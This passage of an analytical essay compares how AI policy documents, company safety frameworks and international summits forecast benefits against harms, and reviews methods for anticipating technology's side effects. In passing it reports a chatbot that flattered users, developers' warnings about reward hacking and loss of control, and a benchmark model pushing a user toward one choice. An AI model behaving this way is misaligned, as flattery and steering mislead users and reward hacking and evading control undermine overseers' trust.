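OpenAI limited the framework to "severe harm", which it defined as the death or grave injury of thousands of people, or hundreds of billions of dollars of damage. It tracked a risk only if it met five criteria:

| Criterion | What it requires |
|---|---|
| Plausible | There is an identifiable way for the harm to happen |
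| Measurable | Testers can measure the ability that causes it |
| Severe | The harm could reach the scale above |
| Net new | People could not already do it with the tools of about 2021 |
| Instantaneous or irremediable | People feel the harm at once, or cannot undo it |

These criteria are sensible for an emergency, but they leave out most self-inflicted side effects. OpenAI's flattering chatbot of April 2025 fails the last one, because its effects built up over conversations and the company could restore the old version within days. Smog would have failed the first in 1905, because nobody knew how exhaust could cause it, and the last in 1970, because catalytic converters could clean it up. Antibiotic resistance might have passed because, although slow, it is very hard to undo, so the criteria do not rule out every gradual harm.

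In the same revision, OpenAI stopped tracking persuasion under the framework and left it to its usage rules and other policies. Later that year, it added emotional reliance to its standard pre-launch tests. These tests bind the company less than a published threshold would, because it did not state in advance what score would stop a release. OpenAI also reserved the right to relax the framework's requirements if a rival released a dangerous model without comparable safeguards.

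Google DeepMind, by contrast, added harmful manipulation to its Frontier Safety Framework in September 2025, alongside weapons, cyberattacks and the automation of AI research. The new threshold concerns models that someone could use to change people's beliefs and behaviour on a large scale when the stakes are high. Sunstein and other critics of the early internet worried that ordinary users would change in similar ways without anyone manipulating them, which the threshold still does not cover.

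### Amodei's essay

*Policy on the AI Exponential* (Amodei, 2026) discusses benefits and harms together. Its forecast relies on scaling laws, the observed pattern that AI gets steadily more capable as developers use more computing power. Amodei wrote in June 2026 that if the pattern holds for only another year or two, we are likely to get "a country of geniuses in a datacenter". That would be between mid-2027 and mid-2028, so this is one of the few forecasts in these documents that could clearly be proved wrong. Amodei runs a company that sells AI, and the forecast is good for its business.

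He listed the harms in the order he expected them to arrive. He considered the cybersecurity risk already present, citing Claude Mythos Preview, an Anthropic model with unusual hacking ability. Biological risks "may soon follow", and serious risks from models acting on their own "may not be far behind". He did not estimate the size of any of these harms or give specific dates for the last two.

Amodei used the Collingridge dilemma to explain why he changed his mind about regulation. In 2023 and 2024, he wrote, Anthropic could see that AI might one day help make biological weapons or misbehave dangerously, but not what form the risk would take or how to test for it. Laws written then might have imposed pointless paperwork and missed the real dangers. So the company supported laws that made developers publish their safety procedures and report incidents, and planned to use the evidence to design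 narrower rules later. By 2026 he thought this evidence was available, and he wanted government to be able to block or reverse the release of a model that failed safety tests.

The reasoning is coherent, but it works better for some harms than for others, because disclosure reveals a harm only if companies look for it. Most of the tests they disclose concern weapons, hacking and loss of control, so the evidence will mostly be about those.

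Amodei modeled his proposed rules on the regulation of cars, aircraft and drugs, especially the work of the Federal Aviation Administration, which certifies aircraft in the United States. An inspector can find a faulty wing before take-off, but smog and many side effects of drugs appeared only after wide use. He also considered slower effects, making economic and tax policy one of his five subjects, and Anthropic published a policy framework for job displacement alongside the essay.

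### The documents side by side

In the table, a threshold means a stated level of danger at which somebody has undertaken to act.

| Document | Benefits forecast | Harms forecast | Number or date | Does anyone have to watch and act? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| America's AI Action Plan, 2025 | New industries, drugs and materials | Losing the race; weapons and cyberattacks (misuse); lost jobs (side effect) | None for either | Agencies test models and study jobs; no threshold |
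| UK AI Opportunities Action Plan, 2025 | Growth, better services, skilled jobs | Falling behind; energy use of data centres (side effect) | Targets for 2030 | A state institute tests models; no threshold |
| White House Accord, 2026 | Not its subject | Weapons and cyberattacks (misuse); unintended hacking (malfunction) | None | Companies, auditors and boards, voluntarily; no threshold |
| International AI Safety Report, 2026 | Not its main subject | All three kinds | Figures on present abilities and use; scenarios to 2030 | Nobody |
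| EU Code, safety chapter, 2025 | Not its subject | Weapons, cyberattacks, manipulation (misuse); loss of control (malfunction); others optional | Companies must estimate dates | Yes, at tiers each company sets |
| OpenAI's framework, 2025 | Not its subject | Weapons and cyberattacks (misuse); AI self-improvement (misuse or malfunction) | Definition of severe harm | Yes, at "High" and "Critical" |
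| Google DeepMind's framework, 2025 | Not its subject | As OpenAI's, plus manipulation (misuse) | None | Yes, at set levels of ability |
| Amodei's essay, 2026 | "A country of geniuses in a datacenter" | Cyberattacks, biological weapons (misuse); autonomy (malfunction); lost jobs (side effect) | One to two years for powerful AI | He proposes that the government should |

As expected, the two national plans forecast benefits at length and treat harm briefly, while the Code and the company frameworks forecast almost no benefits. That omission is reasonable, because these documents are meant to prevent harm and the companies advertise the benefits elsewhere. Amodei's essay is the only one of the eight documents that tries to give substantial attention to both benefits and harms.

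### What content analyses found

Researchers who coded larger sets of AI policy texts found a similar division. For *The global landscape of AI ethics guidelines*, Jobin, Ienca and Vayena (2019) collected 84 sets of guidelines from companies, governments, professional bodies and others around the world, and recorded the ethical principles in each. Avoiding harm appeared in 60 (71%) and doing good in 41 (49%). They suggested that the writers of guidelines were preoccupied with preventing harm, perhaps because people tend to give bad possibilities more weight than good ones.

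In *Talking AI into Being* (2022), Bareis and Katzenbach closely read the national AI strategies of China, the United States, France and Germany. They found that all four governments presented AI as inevitable and hugely disruptive, and mixed sober technical language with grand promises about the nation's future.

Neither result settles much about frontier AI. Jobin and colleagues finished before ChatGPT existed, and a principle such as "do no harm" is a duty, not a forecast of harm. Bareis and Katzenbach interpreted four texts without counting anything. The contrast between guidelines and strategies could also come partly from the two studies' different methods. Still, the table above shows the same contrast in newer texts by different authors.

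### From Bletchley to New Delhi

A series of international summits shows how the emphasis changed over time, because governments wrote a joint text at each.

| Summit | Official name | Main emphasis of the joint text |
|---|---|---|
| Bletchley Park, November 2023 | AI Safety Summit | Serious risks from frontier AI |
| Seoul, May 2024 | AI Seoul Summit | Safety, innovation and inclusivity together |
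| Paris, February 2025 | AI Action Summit | Inclusive and sustainable AI |
| New Delhi, February 2026 | AI Impact Summit | Spreading AI's benefits |

In the Bletchley Declaration, 28 countries, including the United States and China, and the EU recognised AI's "enormous global opportunities". But they devoted most of their attention to frontier models, which they thought could cause "serious, even catastrophic, harm, either deliberate or unintentional". They were most concerned about cybersecurity, biotechnology and disinformation.

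At Seoul six months later, leaders gave innovation and inclusivity equal priority with safety. Of the summits, Seoul also had the most practical result for harm forecasting: sixteen companies promised to publish safety frameworks and to state the level at which a severe risk would become intolerable. This is one reason documents like OpenAI's and Google DeepMind's now have thresholds.

In Paris, about 60 countries signed a statement on inclusive and sustainable AI, but the United States and Britain refused. British officials complained that it did not adequately address national security or explain how global governance would work in practice. JD Vance, the American vice-president, said he had come to talk about AI opportunity rather than AI safety. Within days, the British government renamed its AI Safety Institute the AI Security Institute and told it to focus on crime and national security,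 with no role in questions of bias or free speech.

The Paris statement gave more attention than the Bletchley one to some harmful side effects of ordinary AI use. Its signatories discussed AI's energy use and agreed to set up a network of observatories to study its effects on work. The statement gave less attention to catastrophic risks. Of the two governments that refused to sign, only Britain complained that it neglected security.

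More than 80 governments and international organisations endorsed the New Delhi declaration. One of its seven themes was secure and trusted AI, and the others included skills, access to computing power, science and economic growth. This time the United States joined in, although the White House's *U.S. Promotes AI Adoption, Sovereignty, and Exports at India AI Impact Summit* (2026) shows that its delegation went to promote AI adoption and reject global governance.

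The summits' different purposes explain part of the change. Britain called its summit to discuss safety, and India called its own to discuss what AI could do for developing countries, so the texts would have differed even if nobody's opinion of the risks had changed. By the New Delhi meeting, governments also had other places to discuss danger, including the scientific review published two weeks earlier.

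### Do catastrophes get more of the numbers?

The table of documents suggests that slow side effects get less attention than weapons and cyberattacks. But the one document that surveys all kinds of harm, by Bengio and colleagues, has no fewer figures for slow side effects than for weapons and cyberattacks, although the two sets of figures measure different things.

| Harm | Kind | Example of a figure in the 2026 report | What it measures | Threshold in any of the eight documents? |
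|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cyberattacks | Misuse | AI agent in the top 5% of competing teams | Ability | Yes |
| Biological weapons | Misuse | 23% of leading biology tools open to misuse | Ability | Yes |
| Lost jobs | Side effect | About 60% of jobs in rich countries exposed to AI | Exposure | No |
| Loss of skills | Side effect | Doctors' detection rate without AI down by about 6 points | Harm, in one study | No |

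The last figure comes from a study of colonoscopies at four Polish clinics. Before the clinics introduced an AI system that points out suspicious growths, doctors found at least one precancerous growth in 28% of procedures. Several months afterwards, they found one in 22% of the procedures they did without the system. The researchers observed ordinary practice and did not assign doctors at random, so other changes at the clinics may account for some of the drop. Even so, this is a measurement of harm from using a technology as intended. No comparable measurement exists for biological weapons, because no large-scale AI-assisted biological attack has happened.

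Side effects, unlike catastrophes, can be measured because they are already under way. But "exposed" jobs are not necessarily lost, and a doctor's exposed job may become easier. None of the plans, codes or frameworks estimates how likely a catastrophe is. The figures in OpenAI's framework, thousands of deaths and hundreds of billions of dollars in damage, are thresholds for the harms it covers, not predictions.

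The thresholds, by contrast, show the expected split. All of those in the EU Code and the two company frameworks apply to what a model could do for an attacker or outside human control. The Code allows a company to set a tier for mental health or economic security but does not require it. Before release, testers can ask a model for help with a pathogen and record whether it gives any. No such test exists for whether doctors will lose a skill after several months or whether schoolchildren will learn less, so a threshold for those harms would have to apply after release, to the people who use the model.

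The American plan's research hub for jobs comes closest to that. It is supposed to watch for the side effect as it happens, and its staff would be free to report that AI was replacing workers after all. The plan does not specify how many lost jobs would lead the government to act.

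## How should AI policy documents balance forecasts of benefit and harm?

The eight policy documents set thresholds for what an AI model could do for an attacker or outside human control, but none for lost jobs or lost skills. Their writers could respond by forecasting more harm, forecasting less and preparing for surprises, or keeping roughly their current forecasts and checking them against events, and each option has defenders.

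### Why forecast more harm?

One argument starts from history:

1. People who forecast past technologies neglected the side effects.
2. People who forecast AI will neglect them too, unless somebody makes them look.
3. A harm costs less to prevent than to repair.
4. So policy documents should forecast more harm.

Step 3 has some support. Bliss and colleagues cite a 2002 report from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology, which found that correcting a software error after release costs 30 times as much as correcting it during design. A road network or a habit is presumably harder to correct than a program, though nobody has measured by how much. Step 1 is only partly true, because scientists warned about leaded petrol, DDT and resistant bacteria, but nobody predicted smog or thin eggshells. Step 2 fits AI badly, since developers published warnings about misuse and reward hacking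 years ahead. It fits better for harms that come from giving customers what they like, such as flattery. The argument therefore supports forecasting more self-inflicted side effects, but gives little reason to add another warning about weapons.

In *Machines of Loving Grace*, his 2024 essay on what AI could do for health, poverty and peace, Amodei makes another argument when he explains why he and his company usually talk about risks instead. AI's basic development and "many (not all)" of its benefits seem inevitable to him because powerful market forces drive them. The risks "are not predetermined", and people's actions can greatly change their likelihood, so he argues that work on the risks makes more difference.

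We can apply his reasoning to forecasts:

value of a forecast = chance that it changes a decision × good that the change does

Suppose a forecast that AI will speed up programming has a 1% chance of changing anyone's decision, because firms will buy the tools anyway. Suppose also that a forecast that chatbots will weaken pupils' arithmetic has a 10% chance of changing how schools use them. If both changes would do equal good, the forecast of harm is ten times as useful.

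The argument's weak point is its assumption that benefits arrive by themselves. The market supplies new antibiotics badly, for example. Later in the same essay, Amodei writes that regulation or misplaced fears have greatly reduced the impact of nuclear power, supersonic flight and "even elevators", and that clinical trial rules add unnecessary delay. If he is right, a good forecast of benefit could also change decisions, at least where a rule is holding the benefit back.

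He also writes as if the market drove the benefits and something else drove the risks. That is plausible for biological weapons, which no ordinary customer wants. But a company that trains its chatbot on users' approval can end up selling one that flatters them, so the market produces that harm along with the benefit. The leverage argument is strong here because a harm that customers enjoy will continue until someone other than the buyer or seller looks for it.

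His other reasons for saying little about benefits apply less to governments. He thinks AI companies that praise their own products can sound like propagandists, and that doing it too much damages a person's character. A government with no AI to sell runs less risk of sounding like a propagandist. It also needs estimates of benefit to judge what people would lose from a restriction.

### Why forecast less?

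Critics of alarm also draw on history. In *Artificial Intelligence Is Scary*, an essay for the libertarian Cato Institute, Schlott (2026) concludes that technology makes lives better. City Journal's *The Techlash is Silly. We Still Have to Address It* (2026) dismisses predictions of disaster as wrong and says they make it hard to push important technology forward. An opinion piece in The Washington Times (2026), however, calls the fear of wider gaps in wealth reasonable, because the history of progress is full of such gaps.

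Even if all three are right that technology has made life better on the whole, that would not show that any particular harm was unavoidable. Cars improved many lives and leaded petrol poisoned millions of children, but people could have had cars without the lead. Governments rarely have to decide whether to accept or refuse a whole technology. They decide whether to allow one additive, one feed mixture or one way of training a chatbot, and they can't judge those from the average effect of all technology.

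The critics' premise that feared harms usually don't appear is unproven, because nobody has a fair count of false alarms. But some warnings are certainly false, and every warning takes up readers' attention. A plan that listed a hundred harms would lead readers to ignore all of them. This is a good reason to list few harms and to state what result would show each warning to be wrong.

A more serious objection is that AI can prevent many deaths, so people die when forecasts of harm make officials slow down. There is some evidence for the first claim. In *First, do NOHARM* (2025), a randomised study, AI assistance significantly improved the treatment plans that generalist doctors wrote for specialist-level cases. The researchers scored the plans against a rubric and did not follow patients, so the number of lives at stake is unknown.

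An example with invented numbers shows when the objection succeeds. Suppose a diagnostic system would save 2,000 lives a year, but somebody warns of a hidden flaw that would kill 30,000 people before anyone noticed it. A study would settle the matter and delay the release by a year. If *p* is the probability that the warning is right, the study saves more lives than it costs when:

p × 30,000 > (1 − p) × 2,000

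That is true when *p* is above about 6%. At 2%, the delay would cause 1,960 deaths on average and prevent 600, so the critics would be right to oppose it, but they could know that only because somebody had estimated *p*. The objection is a reason to avoid acting on vague warnings and to make forecasts of harm more exact. Officials can often also reduce the harm from delay by releasing the system to some hospitals first and watching the results.

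The remaining objection is that AI's harms have already been described many times. According to Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2026), Amodei published a sequel to his essay in January 2026 that details the risks, because he worries that governments, technology companies and the public vastly underestimate what could go wrong. He heads a leading AI company, and a hundred scientists review the evidence every year, so one more warning may add nothing.

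This criticism is mostly right about weapons, hacking and loss of control. It is less convincing about skills, learning and dependence, where people have described the harm but hardly anyone has estimated its size or timing. Another essay on chatbots and loneliness would be useless, as the critics suggest, but the first published estimate of how much reading ability a school district will lose by 2029 would be useful.

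### Preparing instead of predicting

In the Knight First Amendment Institute's *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor put less weight on forecasts of any kind. Their argument has three steps:

1. AI will change the economy and society over decades, because inventing a method, turning it into products and getting people to adopt them all take time.
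2. Nobody can usefully forecast much beyond that. At the start of the Industrial Revolution, it would have been worth imagining an industrial world but futile to try to predict electricity or computers.
3. Drastic measures based on the fear of uncontrollable superintelligence would make things much worse if AI turned out to be an ordinary technology.

"AI as Normal Technology" concludes that governments should make reducing uncertainty a major goal in itself and rely mainly on resilience against catastrophes. Resilience is the ability to absorb a shock and recover from it, whatever the cause. A hospital whose doctors can still work without AI is better protected against a power cut, a cyberattack and a faulty update, and nobody has to forecast which will happen.

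The evidence on the speed of change is mixed. ChatGPT had about 800 million weekly users within three years of its launch, but economists still struggle to find its effect on productivity, as Narayanan and Kapoor would expect. Whether change is fast or slow, resilience needs some forecasting. Hospital managers will arrange for doctors to practise without AI only if somebody has told them that doctors' skills may otherwise fade. Narayanan and Kapoor themselves tried to make predictions that could show whether AI was behaving like a normal technology, though they did not give probabilities.

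Their advice on resilience also concerns catastrophes. They expect AI's other downsides, such as inequality, to resemble those of earlier technologies, which is a reason to study how people failed to deal with those earlier downsides.

The philosopher Carissa Véliz is more dismissive of prediction. In *The Future Doesn’t Get Predicted — It Gets Produced* (2026), she responds to claims that AI has more than a 10% chance of destroying humanity by 2030. She advises readers to ask who is making the prediction, who gains if people believe it, and what data support it. She also calls the record of predicting disruptive events "abysmal". That is too harsh for technology in general, since most of Kahn and Wiener's forecasts about computing came true. But her questions are good, and they apply equally to a forecast that AI will add £47 billion a year to the British economy.

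### When nobody has to act

The evidence in the earlier cases best supports the view that the main failure was in responding to warnings. The early warnings about leaded petrol, DDT and penicillin were public, but nobody had to act on them. On this view, a forecast is of little use unless someone has to measure what it describes and act when it reaches a stated level, called a trigger.

Bliss and colleagues assume that most harms from technology result from "failure to recognize and respond to them" before release. Failing to recognise a harm and failing to respond to it need different remedies. More forecasting may help with the first, but it does little when people have recognised a harm and ignored it.

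Officials can only set a trigger for a harm that somebody has thought of, so a trigger would not have helped with smog. Whoever controls a trigger can also move it, as OpenAI reserved the right to do.

The obvious remedy for the second problem is to give the trigger to somebody who does not sell the product. The first is harder, but two of the earlier cases suggest an approach. Researchers traced harm from leaded petrol partly through national surveys of blood lead, and harm from Facebook partly through national surveys of students' health. Governments can detect some unforeseen harms if they regularly measure things people care about, such as sleep, reading and trust, starting before a technology spreads. These surveys cost money every year and will often show nothing, so their funding is easy to cut.

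### Technology assessment in practice

The best-known attempt to forecast both benefits and harms for a government was the US Office of Technology Assessment (OTA). Congress created it in 1972 to give "early indications of the probable beneficial and adverse impacts" of technology. Six senators and six representatives, half from each party, oversaw it. When a congressional committee asked for a study, OTA's staff gathered an advisory panel of experts and interested groups and sent drafts to outside reviewers. The final reports usually listed policy options and their likely effects instead of making a recommendation. The office published about 750 reports.

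Some of these reports seem to have influenced policy. In 1983 OTA found little evidence that lie detectors worked for screening employees, and in 1988 Congress barred most private employers from using them that way. Lie detectors were already an old technology, so the report was a sound review of existing evidence more than a forecast. Nobody seems to have systematically compared OTA's forecasts with what happened later, so their accuracy is unknown.

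OTA could warn Congress about a harm but could not require anyone to monitor it, and a full study often took more than a year. Congress stopped funding it in 1995 as part of wider budget cuts. The Government Accountability Office, which audits federal spending, has since taken up technology assessment, and several European parliaments have their own technology assessment offices. A similar office for AI would need to publish shorter studies and revise them often, because a study that took 18 months would describe models that few people still used.

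### Imagining failure

A cheaper method is the *premortem*, which the psychologist Gary Klein made popular in 2007. A team imagines that its project has already failed, and each member writes down why. This makes it acceptable to voice private doubts. Assuming failure also counters the tendency to think that things we like are safe.

There is less evidence for premortems than their popularity suggests. Deborah Mitchell, Edward Russo and Nancy Pennington found in 1989 that people gave more reasons for an event when told to treat it as certain, though a longer list of reasons is not necessarily a more accurate one. *InvThink* (2025) applies premortem reasoning to language models to make them safer, not to foresee a product's effects on society.

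To find self-inflicted side effects, a team running a premortem also has to imagine that the product sold widely, worked as designed and still did harm. If the team imagines that nobody bought the product, it will find weaknesses in the marketing instead.

### Impact statements

Since 2020, NeurIPS, a leading machine-learning conference, has asked researchers to consider how their work affects society. In its current checklist, which *Is Capability a Liability?* (2026) reproduces with its answers, the conference asks whether a paper discusses both positive and negative effects. It tells researchers to consider harms that could arise when the technology is used as intended and works correctly, when it is used as intended but gives wrong results, and when it is misused. These cases nearly match the division into side effects, malfunctions and misuse, so the checklist includes the right question.

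Authors may not answer it well. The paper's title states that more capable language models make worse forecasts "When It Matters Most", but the negative effect the paper describes is misuse, in which somebody deliberately chooses a scoring rule that hides or exposes a model's ability. Harm to a company that relied on the newest model for its forecasts would be closer to the first kind.

*BLIP* (Pang, Santy and colleagues, 2024) cites earlier research on NeurIPS statements, which found that writing them broadened researchers' thinking but that the statements tended to focus on positive effects. We would expect this from researchers who want reviewers to accept their papers. One researcher interviewed for *BLIP* gave a less cynical explanation, that most of the time people don't know what concrete examples to write.

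### Catalogues of past harms

Pang and colleagues built BLIP to supply those examples. The system collects articles from technology magazines, uses a language model to pick out the ones that describe an undesirable consequence, and briefly summarizes each one. Its first collection started with 42,405 articles on social media, voice assistants and virtual reality, of which it kept 2,616. The researchers checked 50 summaries by hand and found 42 accurate.

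Nine computer science researchers who worked on those three subjects took part in a test of BLIP. Each first listed undesirable consequences from memory, then searched online for more, and finally used BLIP.

| Average per person | From memory | Online search | BLIP |
|---|---|---|---|
| New consequences listed | 6.1 | 3.9 | 7.0 |
| Minutes spent | 7.5 | 8.2 | 10.5 |
| Areas of life covered, such as health or politics | 4.1 | 2.8 | 5.0 |

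Working from memory, specialists who had published in the field ran out of ideas in under eight minutes. Many listed consequences close to their own research and then searched online for similar ones. One who studied mental health on social media stayed with that subject until BLIP showed articles about privacy, the economy and free speech.

The comparison between methods is less reliable because everyone used BLIP last. By then they had run out of easy ideas, which would make BLIP look worse, but they had also practiced for more than 15 minutes, which would make it look better. A catalogue of published harms is also bound to lengthen a list, since it supplies the entries.

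In a second study, six doctoral students looked for consequences relevant to their own projects and saved an average of 7.7 articles in 13 minutes. Three agreed that they would use BLIP for future projects and three were neutral. A robotics researcher felt unqualified to deal with the social and economic effects it listed. Computer scientists had told Do and colleagues much the same, and researchers like these would still be responsible for reading a better list.

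Tang, Zhang and Huang (2026), in *RiskLens*, match past failures to new products automatically. Their system holds 2,034 AI incidents and 10,443 products. A language model describes each product and incident by the same eight features, such as the technology, the setting and the intended users. The system then scores how relevant an incident is to a product:

relevance = σ(β₁m₁ + … + β₈m₈ + β × text similarity + b)

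Each *m* is 1 if the product and the incident share that feature and 0 otherwise. The weights β and the constant *b* come from training, and σ converts the total to a number between 0 and 1. The formula might therefore match a new chatbot for patients with an old failure of a medical advice line, even if their descriptions share few words.

A language model preferred this system's recommendations to those of a simpler one in 86.2% of comparisons, and in 85.3% for products released during the following 20 months. Tang and colleagues then had 21 people familiar with AI use the system, and added 13 features that these participants thought important, such as which vulnerable groups a failure affected. The figure rose to 91.4%. The participants also seemed to consider a wider range of risks. But a language model produced the relevance ratings used to train the system, and a language model also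 judged the results, apart from a sample that people checked. The percentages show that the recommendations look relevant, but not that the products went on to cause similar harm.

Catalogues of incidents, such as the EU Code's incident reports, will also tend to omit gradual losses that nobody can link to a specific date or victim.

### Stories, by users and by machines

Users and other affected people can also describe a future in their own words. Designers sometimes do this through *design fiction*, inventing a world that contains the new technology and exploring its politics and social life. Pang and Reinecke (2023) note in *Anticipating Unintended Consequences of Technology Using Insights from Creativity Support Tools* that such stories may exaggerate and are hard to evaluate, and that existing toolkits assume people already know enough to anticipate the consequences.

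Language models can now write the stories. For *I Don't Think RAI Applies to My Model* (RAI stands for "responsible AI"), Nahar, Yang and colleagues (2025) observed a technology organisation whose data scientists mostly ignored its ethics forms. They then built a system that writes concrete, severe and surprising stories about a developer's own product. In one, an AI system that schedules lift repairs keeps postponing maintenance of the accessible lift because hardly anyone uses it, until the lift traps the only disabled employee for hours. The system works as intended, so this is a self-inflicted side effect.

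In the test, 29 practitioners first listed possible harms of their own projects without help. They then tried again after reading either these vivid stories or ordinary ones that a language model wrote from a simple prompt.

| | Ordinary stories | Vivid stories |
|---|---|---|
| Minutes spent, before and after | 7.5, then 8.3 | 5.4, then 16.6 |
| New categories of harm, on average | 0.31 | 1.38 |

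One participant, a practitioner, had dismissed stereotyping as irrelevant to his system. After reading a vivid story, he thought of his wife's home country and added several harms. This is the best evidence here for asking users, because he drew the harms from his own life.

Nahar and colleagues acknowledge several limits. Everyone first did the task without stories, so practice may explain some of the gain, though it affected both groups. The extra time participants spent could reflect confusion rather than thought. Two months later, the researchers wrote to 25 participants, and nine replied. All six from the vivid group described changes to their work, but people who had changed nothing were probably less likely to reply. The stories were also deliberately severe, and a reader who remembers the trapped employee may overestimate how often such things happen.

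All these experiments measured how many harms people listed, how varied they were or how relevant they looked, but none checked which harms later occurred. A longer list will almost automatically include more of the harms that occur, but a smaller share of its warnings may prove correct, so the methods may be improving foresight or only producing more warnings. Researchers could test this by asking two groups, one with a catalogue and one without, to forecast the harms of a new product, then sealing the lists and scoring them five years later. Using old products would be quicker, but participants would already know what went wrong.

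### A paired forecast

When a policy document uses a benefit to justify spending money or relaxing a rule, it should also forecast the most likely harm from the same use, in the same form. This is more useful than requiring equal space for benefits and harms. A plan that promises better diagnosis, for example, would also have to forecast the effects on doctors.

Loss of skill is a good test for forecasts of harm because it sounds vague. Komninou (2026), in *We've Been Here Before*, thinks that Socrates was not entirely wrong about writing and memory, but that whether our reliance on written records is "a loss or a liberation" probably depends on who you ask. Forecasters therefore have to specify how the loss would harm someone.

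In colonoscopy, one measure is the share of procedures in which doctors find a precancerous growth. In the Polish clinics, that share fell from 28% to 22% in procedures done without AI. The drop matters to patients because missed growths can become cancer. A national screening programme that was about to buy such a system might publish the following pair of forecasts. The dates, probabilities and levels are illustrative.

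| | Benefit | Harm |
|---|---|---|
| Forecast | Doctors will find more growths with AI | Doctors who are used to AI will find fewer without it |
| Measure | Share of procedures with AI in which the doctor finds a growth, against the same clinics' earlier rate | Share of procedures without AI in which the doctor finds a growth, against the same earlier rate |
| Size and date | Up at least 3 points by December 2029 | Down at least 3 points by December 2029 |
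| Probability | 70% | 40% |
| Owner | The screening programme | The screening programme, with an outside auditor |
| Trigger | If the rise is under 1 point, stop paying for the system | If the fall reaches 3 points at any yearly check, doctors do one session in five without AI |

The 40% rests on that one observational study. A forecaster who fully trusted the study would go much higher, while one who thought doctors would soon relearn the skill would go lower. Publishing the number gives them a specific estimate to argue about.

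The programme should choose the AI-free sessions at random, because doctors might otherwise switch the system off for easy patients and distort the comparison. To have an 80% chance of detecting a fall from 28% to 25% with the usual statistical test, it would need about 3,400 procedures before and 3,400 after. Detecting a fall of six points would take only about 800 of each. One clinic could easily miss the smaller fall, so a national programme should be responsible for the forecast. The AI-free sessions will also give doctors some practice, which may reduce the harm a little.

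Putting the two forecasts on one scale allows a decision that neither supports alone. Suppose doctors find growths in 32% of procedures with AI and 22% without it. If *s* is the share of procedures that use AI, the overall rate is:

32 × s + 22 × (1 − s)

This equals the original 28% when *s* is 60%. If the system runs in 80% of procedures, the rate is 30% and patients gain. If cost or breakdowns limit it to half, the rate is 27%, and the programme has paid for a system that leaves patients slightly worse off. A forecast of the benefit alone would have shown a rise of four points.

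Other skills have no such convenient measure, and waiting until 2029 is slow. *Open Benchmark of AI Impact on Humans (ImpactBench)* (2026), which examines how AI models treat simulated users, may provide an earlier signal. One case study concerns help with schoolwork that turns into doing the student's thinking. In another, a model called Terra was asked to help weigh up a job offer and at one point argued for a choice. A regulator could test for this behaviour before release, as testers now do with requests for dangerous pathogens. But a simulated student can't lose a skill, so the benchmark shows only that a model behaves in a way that might cause the harm. Measuring the harm itself would still require testing real students without the chatbot.

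One pair cannot show whether the programme forecasts well, because a 40% forecast is compatible with either result. With many pairs, officials could use the *Brier score*, which is the squared difference between the probability and the outcome, counting 1 if the event happened and 0 if it did not. Lower is better:

- The benefit occurs after a 70% forecast: (0.7 − 1)² = 0.09
- The harm does not occur after a 40% forecast: (0.4 − 0)² = 0.16
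- Either result after a 50% forecast: 0.25

The programme should publish the scoring rule with the forecasts, because *Is Capability a Liability?* warns that the choice of rule can hide or expose a forecaster's ability. Officials should also list harms that nobody forecast, since the scores leave these out. After 50 pairs, officials could compare average scores to see whether they had judged benefits better than harms, and use the list to see how much they had missed.
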